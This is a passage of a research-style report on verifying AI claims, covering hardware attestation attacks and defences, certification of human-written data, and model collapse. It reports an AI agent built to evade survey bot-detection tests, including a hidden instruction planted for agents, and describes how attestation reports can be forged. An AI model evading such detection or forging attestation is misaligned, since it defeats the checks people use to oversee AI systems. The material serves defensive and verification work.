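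A report from a chip in someone's basement fails this comparison even if the attacker has stolen that chip's signing key, because the maker's certificate ties the key to the chip's number. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines in Sakurai's prototype.

Some cloud companies, including Microsoft with Azure, already sign a statement that a protected machine is running in their cloud. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves provide one too, but they don't encrypt memory, so they offer no defence against an Amazon insider with physical access. When *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* surveyed providers, Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines had no such statement, though work on one was reportedly under way. Smaller hosts such as OVH and OpenMetal had none. The Proof of Cloud alliance sends people to confirm which company holds a machine, but visiting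 every processor is slow.

AMD and Intel have their own schemes, and neither covers the other's chips. AMD can issue special signing keys to registered cloud companies. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner certify its machines. Sakurai reported in September 2026 that Intel ships the necessary tools with its attestation software, although the forum post included a complaint that Intel had not released them.

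These certificates all depend on the organisation wanting to keep attackers out, and Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines. If the developer guards the building, the certificate proves only that the developer has the chip. To check M, someone other than the developer would have to control access, such as inspectors or a hosting company with no stake in the result.

A developer could steal a key before the inspectors arrive and use it after they leave. Under Intel's scheme, resetting a machine gives it a new identity number and invalidates certificates for the old one. Inspectors could therefore deal with this threat by securing the machine, resetting it, and only then certifying the new number.

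### Seals and tamper-resistant hardware

The TEE.fail attack took about 15 minutes, so a monthly inspection could not rule it out unless something recorded what happened between visits. Cameras can do this, as can tamper-evident seals, which nuclear inspectors already use. If a seal on a server rack were broken, the verifier could stop accepting reports from that rack until inspectors had reset its machines, even though the broken seal would not prove that anyone had stolen a key.

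A stronger seal destroys the secrets inside when someone opens it. Banks keep important keys in hardware security modules that work this way. Ordinary servers have removable memory and need regular repairs, which makes them harder to enclose. The FlexHEG enclosure for AI chips has no working prototype. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is adding protection against physical attacks to its silicon, but the chip is the programmable Versal Gen 2, not the EPYC server processor that runs confidential virtual machines.

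A lasting fix would change how server processors encrypt memory. Intel's early version of SGX for consumer chips resisted attacks like TEE.fail, but Intel discontinued it, partly because the protection slowed the processor. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Neither guards nor seals would stop Fabricked, Mior or Skyfall, which an operator can carry out through software on a machine that nobody opens.

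### Updates and revocation

Firmware updates address software flaws of this kind, and the verifier can check that they are installed because the attestation report includes version numbers. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the lowest version with the fix for Fabricked as 28 on EPYC 9004 processors and 5 on the newer 9005 series. A verifier that raises its minimum to these values will reject a server without the fix. A protected virtual machine can also use its report to confirm that AMD's repair is in place for a separate flaw, found by Google researchers, that could let an attacker load malicious microcode (the processor's lowest-level instructions).

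Firmware updates take time to reach customers because AMD supplies them to server makers, who then pass them on. When the Mior researchers published their attack, AMD had not yet released all of the platform firmware it planned. In the meantime, a verifier had to either reject every affected server or accept reports that the operator might have forged.

Installing the update does not make earlier reports trustworthy. Suppose M passed test T in October 2026 on an EPYC 9135, the processor on which the researchers demonstrated Mior. The report was valid then, but a developer that ran the server itself controlled the start-up firmware and could have used the flaw before anyone announced it. Even if the developer installed the update in December, the verifier should repeat T on an updated server or find other evidence that M took the test.

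Revocation deals with keys that the verifier knows or suspects to be stolen. The chip maker can publish a list of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept, but someone has to report the theft first and the maker may be slow to act. With custody certificates, the organisation guarding the machines can withdraw its own approval at once. Checking Sakurai's list added less than a millisecond. Revocation can't help if nobody notices the theft, so it works best with seals or inspections that reveal when a theft may have happened.

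### Tying the report to the connection

A secure internet connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides exchange messages to agree on secret keys. Many attested services deliver their attestation report during the handshake. Sardar and colleagues analysed seven ways of linking the report to the connection at this stage, using software that searches a mathematical model of the protocol for attacks, and all seven failed. One of the seven combines a nonce with the server's public key, the same two items that WhatsApp's app checks.

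The result depends on the substantial assumption that the attacker has the server's connection key, which is supposed to stay inside the TEE. But Skyfall shows that a hostile host can sometimes read keys from a protected machine, and Sardar and colleagues add that a faulty random-number generator could make keys predictable. An attacker with the key could show the verifier a genuine report from an approved server while redirecting the verifier's messages to another machine, which might run a different model.

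They recommend sending the report after the handshake, when it can include a value derived from the secret that only the two ends of that connection share. A report from another connection would not match. The company Privasys made this change in September 2026, and an industry group archived its vulnerable software in July. Sardar and colleagues considered Meta's implementation and Edgeless Systems' product Contrast still vulnerable. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes another design, which attests that the key material the server sends for the current connection came from inside the protected environment.

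The flaw has an official severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. Sardar and colleagues take this as a sign that attested connections are among the weakest parts of the technology. But the scores are a poor guide for AI verification. TEE.fail has no score because chipmakers consider it out of scope, yet it would be one of the most useful attacks for a developer that owned its servers.

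### Reports from several chip makers

A verifier that doubts one chip maker can ask the developer to run the same computation on chips from two makers. If the developer has an independent 5% chance of forging reports from each maker's chips, its chance of forging reports from both is 0.05², or 0.25%. With three makers, the chance falls to about 0.01%. If at least one machine reports its result correctly, a false result from another machine will not match it.

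Using more makers increases the risk of a leak if M's weights are on all the machines, because an attacker needs to break only one of them. With the same 5% chance for each maker, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% for two makers and 14.3% for three. A regulator who wants confidence in a test result may therefore want several makers involved, while a developer worried about theft may want only one.

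An ordinary AI server combines attestation reports from two makers, one for the processor and one for the NVIDIA GPU, but the two reports are not independent checks. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the TEE.fail researchers also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation. That attestation relies on the protected virtual machine on the processor, so breaking the processor's protection was enough to discredit both reports.

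Operators can already buy both AMD and Intel servers, so this defence needs no new hardware. But if both servers use NVIDIA GPUs, a backdoor in the GPU would affect both results. If the GPUs come from different makers, the verifier has to allow for rounding differences. Using different brands also doesn't guarantee independence. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, and Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on makers based in one country.

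### Open designs and keys bound to the chip

Publishing the design of the root of trust would let outsiders look for mistakes and deliberate backdoors. OpenTitan, Caliptra and other projects publish designs for security chips, and some are used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. The published designs cover only the small component that stores keys and measures software, while the rest of a server processor or AI chip remains closed. Outsiders also need to confirm that the factory followed the published design. Researchers are working on IRIS, a method of inspecting a finished chip without destroying it, but Cankaya's warning that even an electron microscope may miss sabotage applies here too.

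In most current chips, the maker creates a secret and fixes it in the circuitry, so the maker could keep a copy. Another approach, a physically unclonable function, addresses this risk by deriving the key from tiny variations in the silicon that no factory can reproduce on purpose. It also addresses theft, because the chip derives the key again each time it needs it instead of storing it, and opening the chip to measure the variations tends to destroy them.

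Hardware attestation doesn't prevent a chip's maker from certifying an ordinary software key as if it belonged to a chip. A public log of every certified chip would make this riskier for the maker, because inspectors could compare the log with a chip register and investigate any certificate that had no matching chip.

Physically unclonable functions already exist in simpler devices, but no one has built a full trusted execution environment (TEE) on open hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a four-year research programme for a signing chip of this kind. It also describes a broader open TEE, which still needs a feasibility study.

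### Checks that do not rely on the chip

Recomputation, network taps and power readings can expose a false report whatever its cause, because they do not depend on the chip's keys. Suppose the developer forges reports containing M's hash, 9b1e…, but uses a cheaper model for 10% of its answers. A verifier that reruns 29 randomly chosen answers on its own machines has about a 95% chance of picking at least one from the wrong model. To detect the substitution, the verifier also needs M's weights and a comparison sensitive enough to tell the two models apart.

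An auditor with access to the weights can already rerun answers, but the gateways and memory tests for whole data centres remain largely untested. These checks are also less convenient than attestation, which lets a customer anywhere check a report in a fraction of a second. A verifier could therefore accept attestation reports for everyday use and check a random sample by other means. A developer that had found a way to forge reports would then risk exposure with each forgery.

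### Signatures that must last for years

If a dispute about M arose ten years after test T, the verifier would need to check the old report again. The Intel and AMD chips discussed here sign their reports with elliptic-curve keys, and AMD certifies its chips' keys with 4,096-bit RSA keys. A large enough quantum computer could break both methods. Someone who recovered AMD's main private key in 2035 could create a false report dated 2026 with a valid chain of certificates.

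To prepare for this, NIST, the US standards agency, proposed in a 2024 draft plan to disallow both kinds of signature after 2035.

The leading replacement is ML-DSA, a US standard for signatures that should resist quantum computers. Its security relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have studied these problems for less time than they have studied factoring, so a new attack could still weaken it.

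A report that must last is safest if its signatures don't depend on a single kind of mathematics. The signer could attach both an elliptic-curve signature and an ML-DSA signature, so that a forger would have to break both. It could also use SLH-DSA, a 2024 standard that relies only on hash functions. An SLH-DSA signature takes up at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve signature on an AMD report, but the extra size hardly matters for a document that the chip signs once per test.

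Attestation hardware is only beginning to support post-quantum signatures. Version 2.0 of the open Caliptra design includes circuits for ML-DSA, but verifiers won't benefit until a chip maker builds the design into new products. Software inside a TEE can add a post-quantum signature today, but the verifier would still rely on the chip's elliptic-curve signature to know that the software and its new key were genuine.

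A transparency log can protect existing reports without new chips. On the day of test T, the developer logs the hash of the complete report, together with the certificates and revocation lists that applied that day. A forger in 2035 could imitate the signatures but could not backdate an entry if independent parties had kept the log's root hash from 2026. No known quantum method makes it practical to find a different document with the same SHA-256 hash. The log protects only reports logged before the signature scheme failed, so a verifier who expects to need a report later should log it now.

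## Certifying that data was made by people

The developer also claims that people wrote the text in D. Neither a training transcript nor an attestation report can confirm this, because both cover only what happens after the text exists. Evidence about who wrote a text has to be collected while it is being written.

### Four claims about a document

A supplier that sells "human data" may be making any of four claims:

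- **Date:** the data existed before machines could generate anything like it.
- **Capture:** a particular device, such as a camera, recorded it.
- **Personhood:** a distinct real person signed it.
- **Composition:** a person composed it, by choosing the words or making the judgement.

The developer claims that people composed the data in D. Suppose an annotation firm hires Ana to write a 600-word essay for D. She has a model write the essay, copies it out by hand and photographs the page with a camera that signs its pictures. She then types up the text, signs it with a credential that proves she is a real person, and enters the text's hash in a transparency log the same day. The log entry, the camera's signature and the credential are all genuine, but a model composed the essay.

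People have long certified such facts separately. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023) gives the example of telegrams, which carried a stamp with the sending office and the date. The stamp did not show who had composed the message, but until recently the author had to be a person.

Composition also needs a definition. Ana might write the essay herself and let a model correct her grammar, or she might ask it for an outline. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a study of survey respondents, counted any answer written with a model's help, because researchers cannot tell whether a model polished an answer or wrote all of it. A contract for human data should therefore state which tools writers may use.

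### Dated archives and commitments

Age is the simplest evidence that people composed a text. The verifier has to choose a cut-off date. ChatGPT made a capable text generator available to the public in November 2022, but some developers had used GPT-3 since 2020 and GPT-2 since 2019. A cautious verifier might accept only text from before 2019, though translation programs and other older software produced some of that too.

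A document's age can be proved only if someone published its hash or gave a copy to an independent archive before the cut-off. Suppose a forum hashed its million posts into a tree in December 2018 and printed the root hash in a newspaper. When it sells a post to the developer in 2026, the verifier can check the post against the printed root, just as it would check an entry in a transparency log.

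Timestamping services now serve the same purpose as the newspaper. *Witnessd* (Condrey, 2026) uses two kinds. A timestamp authority signs a hash together with the time, while OpenTimestamps combines many hashes and records the result in a Bitcoin transaction that anyone can inspect.

A timestamp shows only that a document existed at that moment. If a forum publishes its first hash in 2026, a post dated 2015 may still have been written by a model a week before the hash. For collections without an early hash, the verifier must rely on records from a library or web archive. The evidence is stronger if several independent archives hold the same copy.

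Timestamps can't certify that new text was made by people, because a model can also write an essay and timestamp it today. Old text is in fixed supply and contains nothing about recent events. Models have also trained on much of it, which makes it less useful for tests.

### Signatures from cameras

For photographs, audio and video, the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an alliance of software companies, newsrooms and non-profit organisations. As the Harvard Library Innovation Lab explained in 2023, C2PA software embeds a manifest in each file. The manifest is a signed list of statements about where the file came from and when and how it was made.

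Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. The camera hashes the picture, records the hash, the time and the camera model in a manifest, and signs it. The photographer then crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard. The program adds a second signed manifest, which records the crop and contains a hash of the new version. A newspaper can check both signatures and follow their certificates back to the camera maker and the software company. If someone later repaints the water, the picture no longer matches its hash.

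Anyone can also strip out the manifest, so an unsigned picture may still be genuine. Some services keep copies of manifests and can match a stripped file to its original record.

The main weakness is that a camera signs whatever light reaches its sensor, so someone who photographs a generated image on a good screen gets a valid signature. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, its system can check that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject, not a flat screen. Sony also warns that its reports verify how a picture was made, not whether it shows what someone claims. The depth check would help little with Ana's essay, since a genuine handwritten page is also flat.

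Signing typed text raises other problems. In 2023, the leading open-source C2PA tool had no built-in support for text and had to keep the manifest in a separate file. Even with better support, a word processor's signature could show when Ana saved the essay but not whether she had copied it from her phone.

### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in an update on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. Owners had to request a digital certificate through Nikon's cloud service and load it onto the camera.

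Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned a Z6 III, soon found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. He got it to sign a picture that consisted mostly of an unsigned photograph. Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a stronger demonstration that Horshack then made. He used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's file format and put it through the multiple-exposure mode. His camera signed an exact digital copy of the generated image, which therefore had none of the telltale signs of a photographed screen.

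Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued and told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof of origin, so honest photographers lost their evidence too. The earlier suspension had stopped new owners from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud.

Revocation also had little effect on people who checked pictures, because the available tools could look up whether a certificate was still valid but did not do so by default. When Horshack turned this check on, his pictures failed, and he asked the developers of the main open-source tool to turn it on by default. The cryptography had worked throughout. The flaw was in what the system allowed into the signed record, as with the unmeasured settings file in WhatsApp's service.

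### Support in cameras and phones

Camera makers have continued to extend the technology. In May, Canon (2026) announced a C2PA system for news organisations, available first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It supports the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II and adds trusted timestamps. Pageau (2026) reported on 2 December that Sony had opened its service to individual photographers. A signing licence costs $24.99 a year and covers still images but not video.

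Most camera makers add signing through firmware, but Leica builds a dedicated chip into the camera, according to The Phoblographer. Google brought signing to ordinary phone users in 2025 with the Pixel 10, whose camera app attaches C2PA data to photographs. A developer that buys photographs could use these signatures to exclude many generated images. It would still need other evidence that people wrote the captions and labels, because those do not come from the camera.

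### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a distinct real person without revealing which one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and websites must not be able to link a person's activity across sites, even with the issuer's help.

Suppose Ana shows an issuer her passport. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer adds a commitment to that number to a public list. When she joins an annotation site, her phone hashes the secret together with the site's name to get the pseudonym 71ac…, then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the same secret matches an entry on the list. If Ana tries to open a second account there, the phone produces 71ac… again and the site refuses. On another site her pseudonym is 0d93…, so the two sites cannot match their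 records.

World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity, uses biometrics to prevent anyone from registering twice. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, converts the images into a numerical code and compares the code with those of earlier users. The person's phone can then prove to a website that its owner has registered, without revealing the code.

Credentials that tie each account to a different person could stop a firm from inventing 500 annotators, or one annotator from running 50 accounts. But an annotator can still sign an essay pasted from a model, rent out the credential, or let an AI agent use it. A site could make lending harder by asking for a new face scan before each task, but the scan would not show whether the annotator was copying from a chatbot on a second screen.

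The survey company Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants". *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45% of the participants recruited through Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have pasted their own notes, but an identity check cannot show whether a participant wrote an answer or took it from a chatbot.

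### Recording how someone writes

Proof-of-process systems record the act of writing. Condrey's Witnessd runs on the writer's computer and delays keystrokes by 0.5 to 3 milliseconds, too little for a typist to notice. It calculates each delay from a secret number for the session, the keystroke's position, a hash of the document at that moment, and the typing rhythm.

Suppose Ana presses her 120th key, and hashing these values gives 3,141,592,653. The program divides this by 2,500, which leaves a remainder of 153, and adds the minimum delay of 500 microseconds to get a delay of 653 microseconds. A verifier who knows the session secret can repeat the calculation. A forger without the secret would have about a 1 in 10¹⁷⁰ chance of guessing 50 delays correctly.

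In Condrey's tests, all 1,000 genuine records passed and all 30,000 forgeries failed. But the verifier needs to check Ana, and she controls the computer. Condrey acknowledges that someone with full control of the operating system could read the secret and forge a record. A Trusted Platform Module makes this harder by keeping secrets in separate hardware.

Ana could cheat more easily by reading a model's essay on her phone and typing it in, which would produce a valid record. Condrey acknowledges that the system proves that typing took place, not where the ideas came from. Copying 600 words takes less than 12 minutes at 52 words a minute, the average in a study of 168,000 typists.

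Condrey tried to close this gap in a second paper, *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026). People composing text tend to pause before difficult passages because they are still working out what to say, whereas people copying text type at a steadier pace. Condrey measures the correlation between how complex each piece of text is and how long the typist paused before it. The correlation is typically 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying.

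In a test with 4,971 writers and four kinds of attack, a classifier based on seven features of keystroke timing ranked a genuine record above a fake one 83% of the time. That is too weak to judge a single essay. If the scores of genuine and fake records follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of honest writers would catch only about 38% of fakes, and catching 90% of fakes would mean rejecting about 47% of honest writers. Condrey reports better results against simple pasting.

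Revisions are another clue to whether someone composed a text or copied it. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) gives a revision ratio of 0.23 for composing and 0.02 for copying. Ana could get round this test by writing part of the essay herself and pasting in the rest, since one large insertion looks much like a legitimate revision. She could also ask the model for false starts to type and delete. Condrey argues that a copyist could not reproduce the fine timing of real composition, because typists do not consciously control it. Condrey works for Writerslogic, the company that develops Witnessd, so independent tests with people paid to fool the system would be valuable.

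### How often people use models for paid work

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made an early estimate of how often crowd workers submit generated text. They paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform $1 for each summary of a medical abstract. To recognise ChatGPT's style, they trained a classifier on generated summaries and on 128 that workers had written for a study in 2019, so their method depended on human text known to predate ChatGPT. The classifier flagged 15 to 21 of the 46 new summaries (33% to 46%), depending on how strict they made it. It flagged none of the five summaries that workers typed without pasting. The sample was small, and summarising is easy for language models.

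Xu and Malkin ran a more typical survey, about privacy and drones, in July and August 2025. They looked for signs of model use in the answers and in keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs. They flagged under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. These figures are estimates because they could not confirm which answers came from models.

AI agents can also complete a whole survey without a person. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took a survey in person. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did, including one for unnatural typing and one with an instruction hidden in transparent text that only software would read. They then applied these five tests to seven online platforms.

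| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. Some people online may also have failed because they looked up answers or pasted text. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests was never caught, although it took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. Cheaper models would weaken the protection that this cost provides.

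Prolific's study of 5,200 respondents, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found fewer agents, detecting them in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% elsewhere. Prolific has a commercial interest in this result. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) adds that the flagged responses looked more like those of scripted bots than of chatbots. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so its figures are weak evidence about the sources from which developers can buy data now.

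These studies suggest that identity checks can keep most agents out, but that people still use models themselves. In a survey of around 800 Prolific participants, described by Stanford GSB, about a third said they used models for open-ended answers at least sometimes.

Researchers often struggle to recognise such answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowd workers. Of those, 44 had noticed model use, mostly from writing style and suspiciously fast work. Six of the 44 had kept the suspect answers in their data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey.

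Professional annotators use models too, although no study here measures how many. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed contractors who rate and improve ChatGPT's answers. One said supervisors had caught many people using AI in a workforce of thousands. An internal document told reviewers to look for an overall pattern and not to use AI detectors, which it called unreliable. It also told them not to explain their suspicions, because annotators could then hide the signs. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said it bans the use of language models and immediately removes anyone it catches.

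Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answers to sabotage the models. A certificate that a person made those labels would still be correct, so a buyer also has to check their quality.

### Writing rooms, audits and interviews

Supervision is a more direct check on whether a person composed a text than any of the cryptographic methods. In a supervised writing room, Ana would hand over her phone and work on a computer without internet access while someone watched. She could still memorise a short text or hide an earpiece, but copying a long essay would be difficult, especially if she learned the topic only on arrival. Zhang and colleagues relied on the same principle when they used people surveyed in person to calibrate their automatic tests.

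Writing rooms are expensive. Suppose writers produce 500 words an hour and each hour costs $40, including the room and the supervisor. Writing 200-word model answers for the 1,000 questions in test T would take 400 hours and cost $16,000. At the same rate, a training set of a billion words would cost $80 million, and one of a trillion words $80 billion. Writing rooms therefore suit tests and small, valuable datasets.

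To link an essay written in the room to the checks on training, the supervisor can sign a certificate containing the finished essay's hash, the date and the rules on permitted tools. The developer can later prove that a document with the same hash is in the training data D. The verifier still has to trust the supervisor, though two supervisors from different organisations would be harder to bribe than one.

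Auditing an annotation firm costs much less per document. An auditor could make unannounced visits, compare pay records with the work delivered, and check how the firm investigates suspected model use. These checks could expose a firm that invents workers or ignores cheating, but not an individual who cheats carefully at home. Because the firm loses money when it rejects finished work, it has a reason to overlook cheating, so the auditor should not depend on the firm for payment.

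Interviewers could test randomly chosen writers by asking why they chose an example or what they cut from an earlier draft, then having them write a similar paragraph on the spot. Suppose 10% of a firm's writers use models against the rules and interviewers recognise 60% of those they interview. Each interview then has a 6% chance of exposing one of them, so 49 interviews have a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

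Honest writers can fail too, because they are nervous or have forgotten what they wrote. If 5% of them do, 49 interviews would produce about five failures at this firm and two or three at a completely honest one. The verifier would need about 150 interviews for an 80% chance of telling the two firms apart. A failed interview is therefore a reason to give the writer a supervised task rather than dismiss her.

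Cryptographic methods and supervision work best together. Supervision and interviews provide evidence that a person wrote each document. Signatures and timestamps protect that evidence by preventing a supplier from swapping or backdating files later, and they cost almost nothing per document. A buyer could use a supervised writing room for test T, and credentials, audits and random interviews for the far larger dataset D.

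### Privacy, exclusion and surveillance

Provenance records can endanger the people who make the data. A photographer who signs pictures of a protest may face retaliation if the police can trace the certificate. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* describes work on signatures that hide the signer's identity, with options ranging from pseudonyms to stronger anonymity. The group has released a prototype. More anonymity makes it harder to hold a dishonest signer accountable.

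Biometric credentials are also risky because nobody can replace an iris after a leak. Spain's data protection authority ordered World ID's operators to stop collecting biometric data in March 2024, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered them to delete the data they had collected there. Supporters reply that websites receive only a zero-knowledge proof. This protects users from the websites, but they still have to trust the device that scans them. Letting people choose among issuers, including some that accept ordinary identity documents, would reduce that dependence, but each extra issuer might give the same person another credential.

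Keystroke timing can also identify people. Condrey rounds each interval down to a multiple of 5 milliseconds, which blurs the small differences between typists more than the long pauses when someone is thinking. The estimate of how much privacy this preserves comes from a model, not from measurements on rounded data.

The same method may misjudge people who write in a second language, have a motor impairment or type with two fingers, and its thresholds come mostly from languages in the Latin script. Condrey points out that the correlation compares each person's pauses with one another, so a slow typist can still pass, and suggests recording a personal baseline first. Neither the comparison nor the baseline helps people who dictate, because they produce no keystrokes. A buyer that wants data from a wide range of people would have to offer another way to certify their work, such as an interview.

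Workers may have little power to refuse monitoring. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article about people who train AI models, follows an unemployed writer who uses the name Katya. Mercor required her to pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer, and she signed the contract at once because she needed the money. The project stopped two days after she started, and the company later cancelled it. Firms say they cannot otherwise enforce a ban on AI. They could still limit monitoring to work sessions, keep the records only briefly, and provide computers so that workers don't have to install the software on their personal ones.

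Less intrusive measures may also work. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no sign that any of them did, though the group was too small to prove that the request was the reason. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced model use but led to worse answers.

### What the law requires

European and Californian law mainly require companies to label what machines make, and neither creates a certificate that a person composed a text.

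Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. The original act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extra time for systems already on the market. The rule does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or leave the user's material substantially unchanged.

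Article 50 also requires organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated. They need not do so if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could therefore lawfully publish a generated article without a label, and a developer that collected the article for D might count it as human-made.

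California's AI Transparency Act covers image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users, but not text generators. As amended in October 2025, it requires them, from 2 August 2026, to embed hidden information in their output about the company, the system and the time of creation, and to offer a free detection tool. From January 2027, large online platforms must let users see provenance data attached to the content they distribute. From January 2028, companies that make new cameras, phones and other recording devices for sale in the state must offer owners a way to embed information about the device and the time of capture.

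These laws could help a developer remove generated material from D, particularly images. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab has suggested a shared database in which AI companies would record the hashes of their models' output. People often edit a model's text, so the database would also have to recognise near-copies, which can lead to mistakes. Neither a missing label nor a missing database entry would show that a person composed a text. The text might come from a model whose company ignores the rules, or someone like Ana might have typed out a model's answer by hand.

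## Using certified human data to train and test models

A supervised writing room is affordable for test T but far too expensive for a whole training set, so a developer has to decide which data is worth paying to certify as human-made. The reasons for paying are much stronger for test data than for training data.

### Model collapse

The main worry about training on machine-written text is model collapse, in which successive generations of models, each trained on the previous generation's output, gradually lose the variety of the original data. Suppose a collection of 100 stories has 60 about dogs, 39 about cats and one about an otter. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 100 new stories, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of the new stories is about an otter is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can learn about otters, because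 nothing in its training data mentions them. The chance that otters have disappeared rises to 53% after two generations and about 84% after ten.

The shares of dogs and cats also drift at random, and neither animal can return once its share reaches zero. After enough rounds, every story is about the same animal. The chance that this animal is a dog is 60%, the share of dog stories in the original collection.

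*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the loss of rare material "early collapse" and the later narrowing "late collapse". It proves a similar result for a bell curve repeatedly refitted to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve. The curve's width shrinks to zero, while its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Real models add errors because they never learn the proportions in their training data exactly.

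Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and so on. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. The first generation scored 34 on real articles, compared with 115 before the extra training. Later generations did worse, but only slightly when each round kept a random 10% of the original data. Given a passage about medieval churches, the first generation wrote more about churches, while the fifth wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

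### Keeping the original data

Developers rarely throw away their old data, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared adding new data to the old in each round with replacing the old data. They calculated the difference for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round replaces the data, every round adds as much error as the first model had, so the error after n rounds is n times the first model's error.

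If the data accumulate, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the collection when they arrive. Their noise therefore has 1/i of its former effect, and their contribution to the squared error is 1/i² as large. The total after n rounds is

e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10e with replacement and 1.55e with accumulation.

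Experiments with language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters gave the same result. Replacing the training data with model output made each generation worse, while adding the output to the existing data kept the error steady or reduced it. Image models still got slowly worse when data accumulated, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses.

The language experiments used children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as their original data, so the protection came from keeping that data, not from human authorship. A developer can get the same protection from a dated archive without certifying who wrote each document.

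*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), however, proved in a simplified mathematical model that training on a mixture of real and synthetic data generally still leads to collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares training on the mixture with training on real data alone.

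In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They describe an image model whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse, while another called it evidence that collapse had not occurred. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom worked on the accumulation study, argue that the most catastrophic predictions assume developers delete all their old data. They still take the loss of rare material seriously, partly because it could harm groups that the data already represent poorly. A developer with a limited budget therefore has more reason to buy human text on rare subjects or in little-used languages than to buy additional ordinary web text.

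The kind of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study of more than 1,000 models, found that models trained on one-third reworded web text and two-thirds natural web text could reach the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training only on reworded text was no faster. Mixtures with generated textbooks showed some of the patterns predicted by theories of model collapse.

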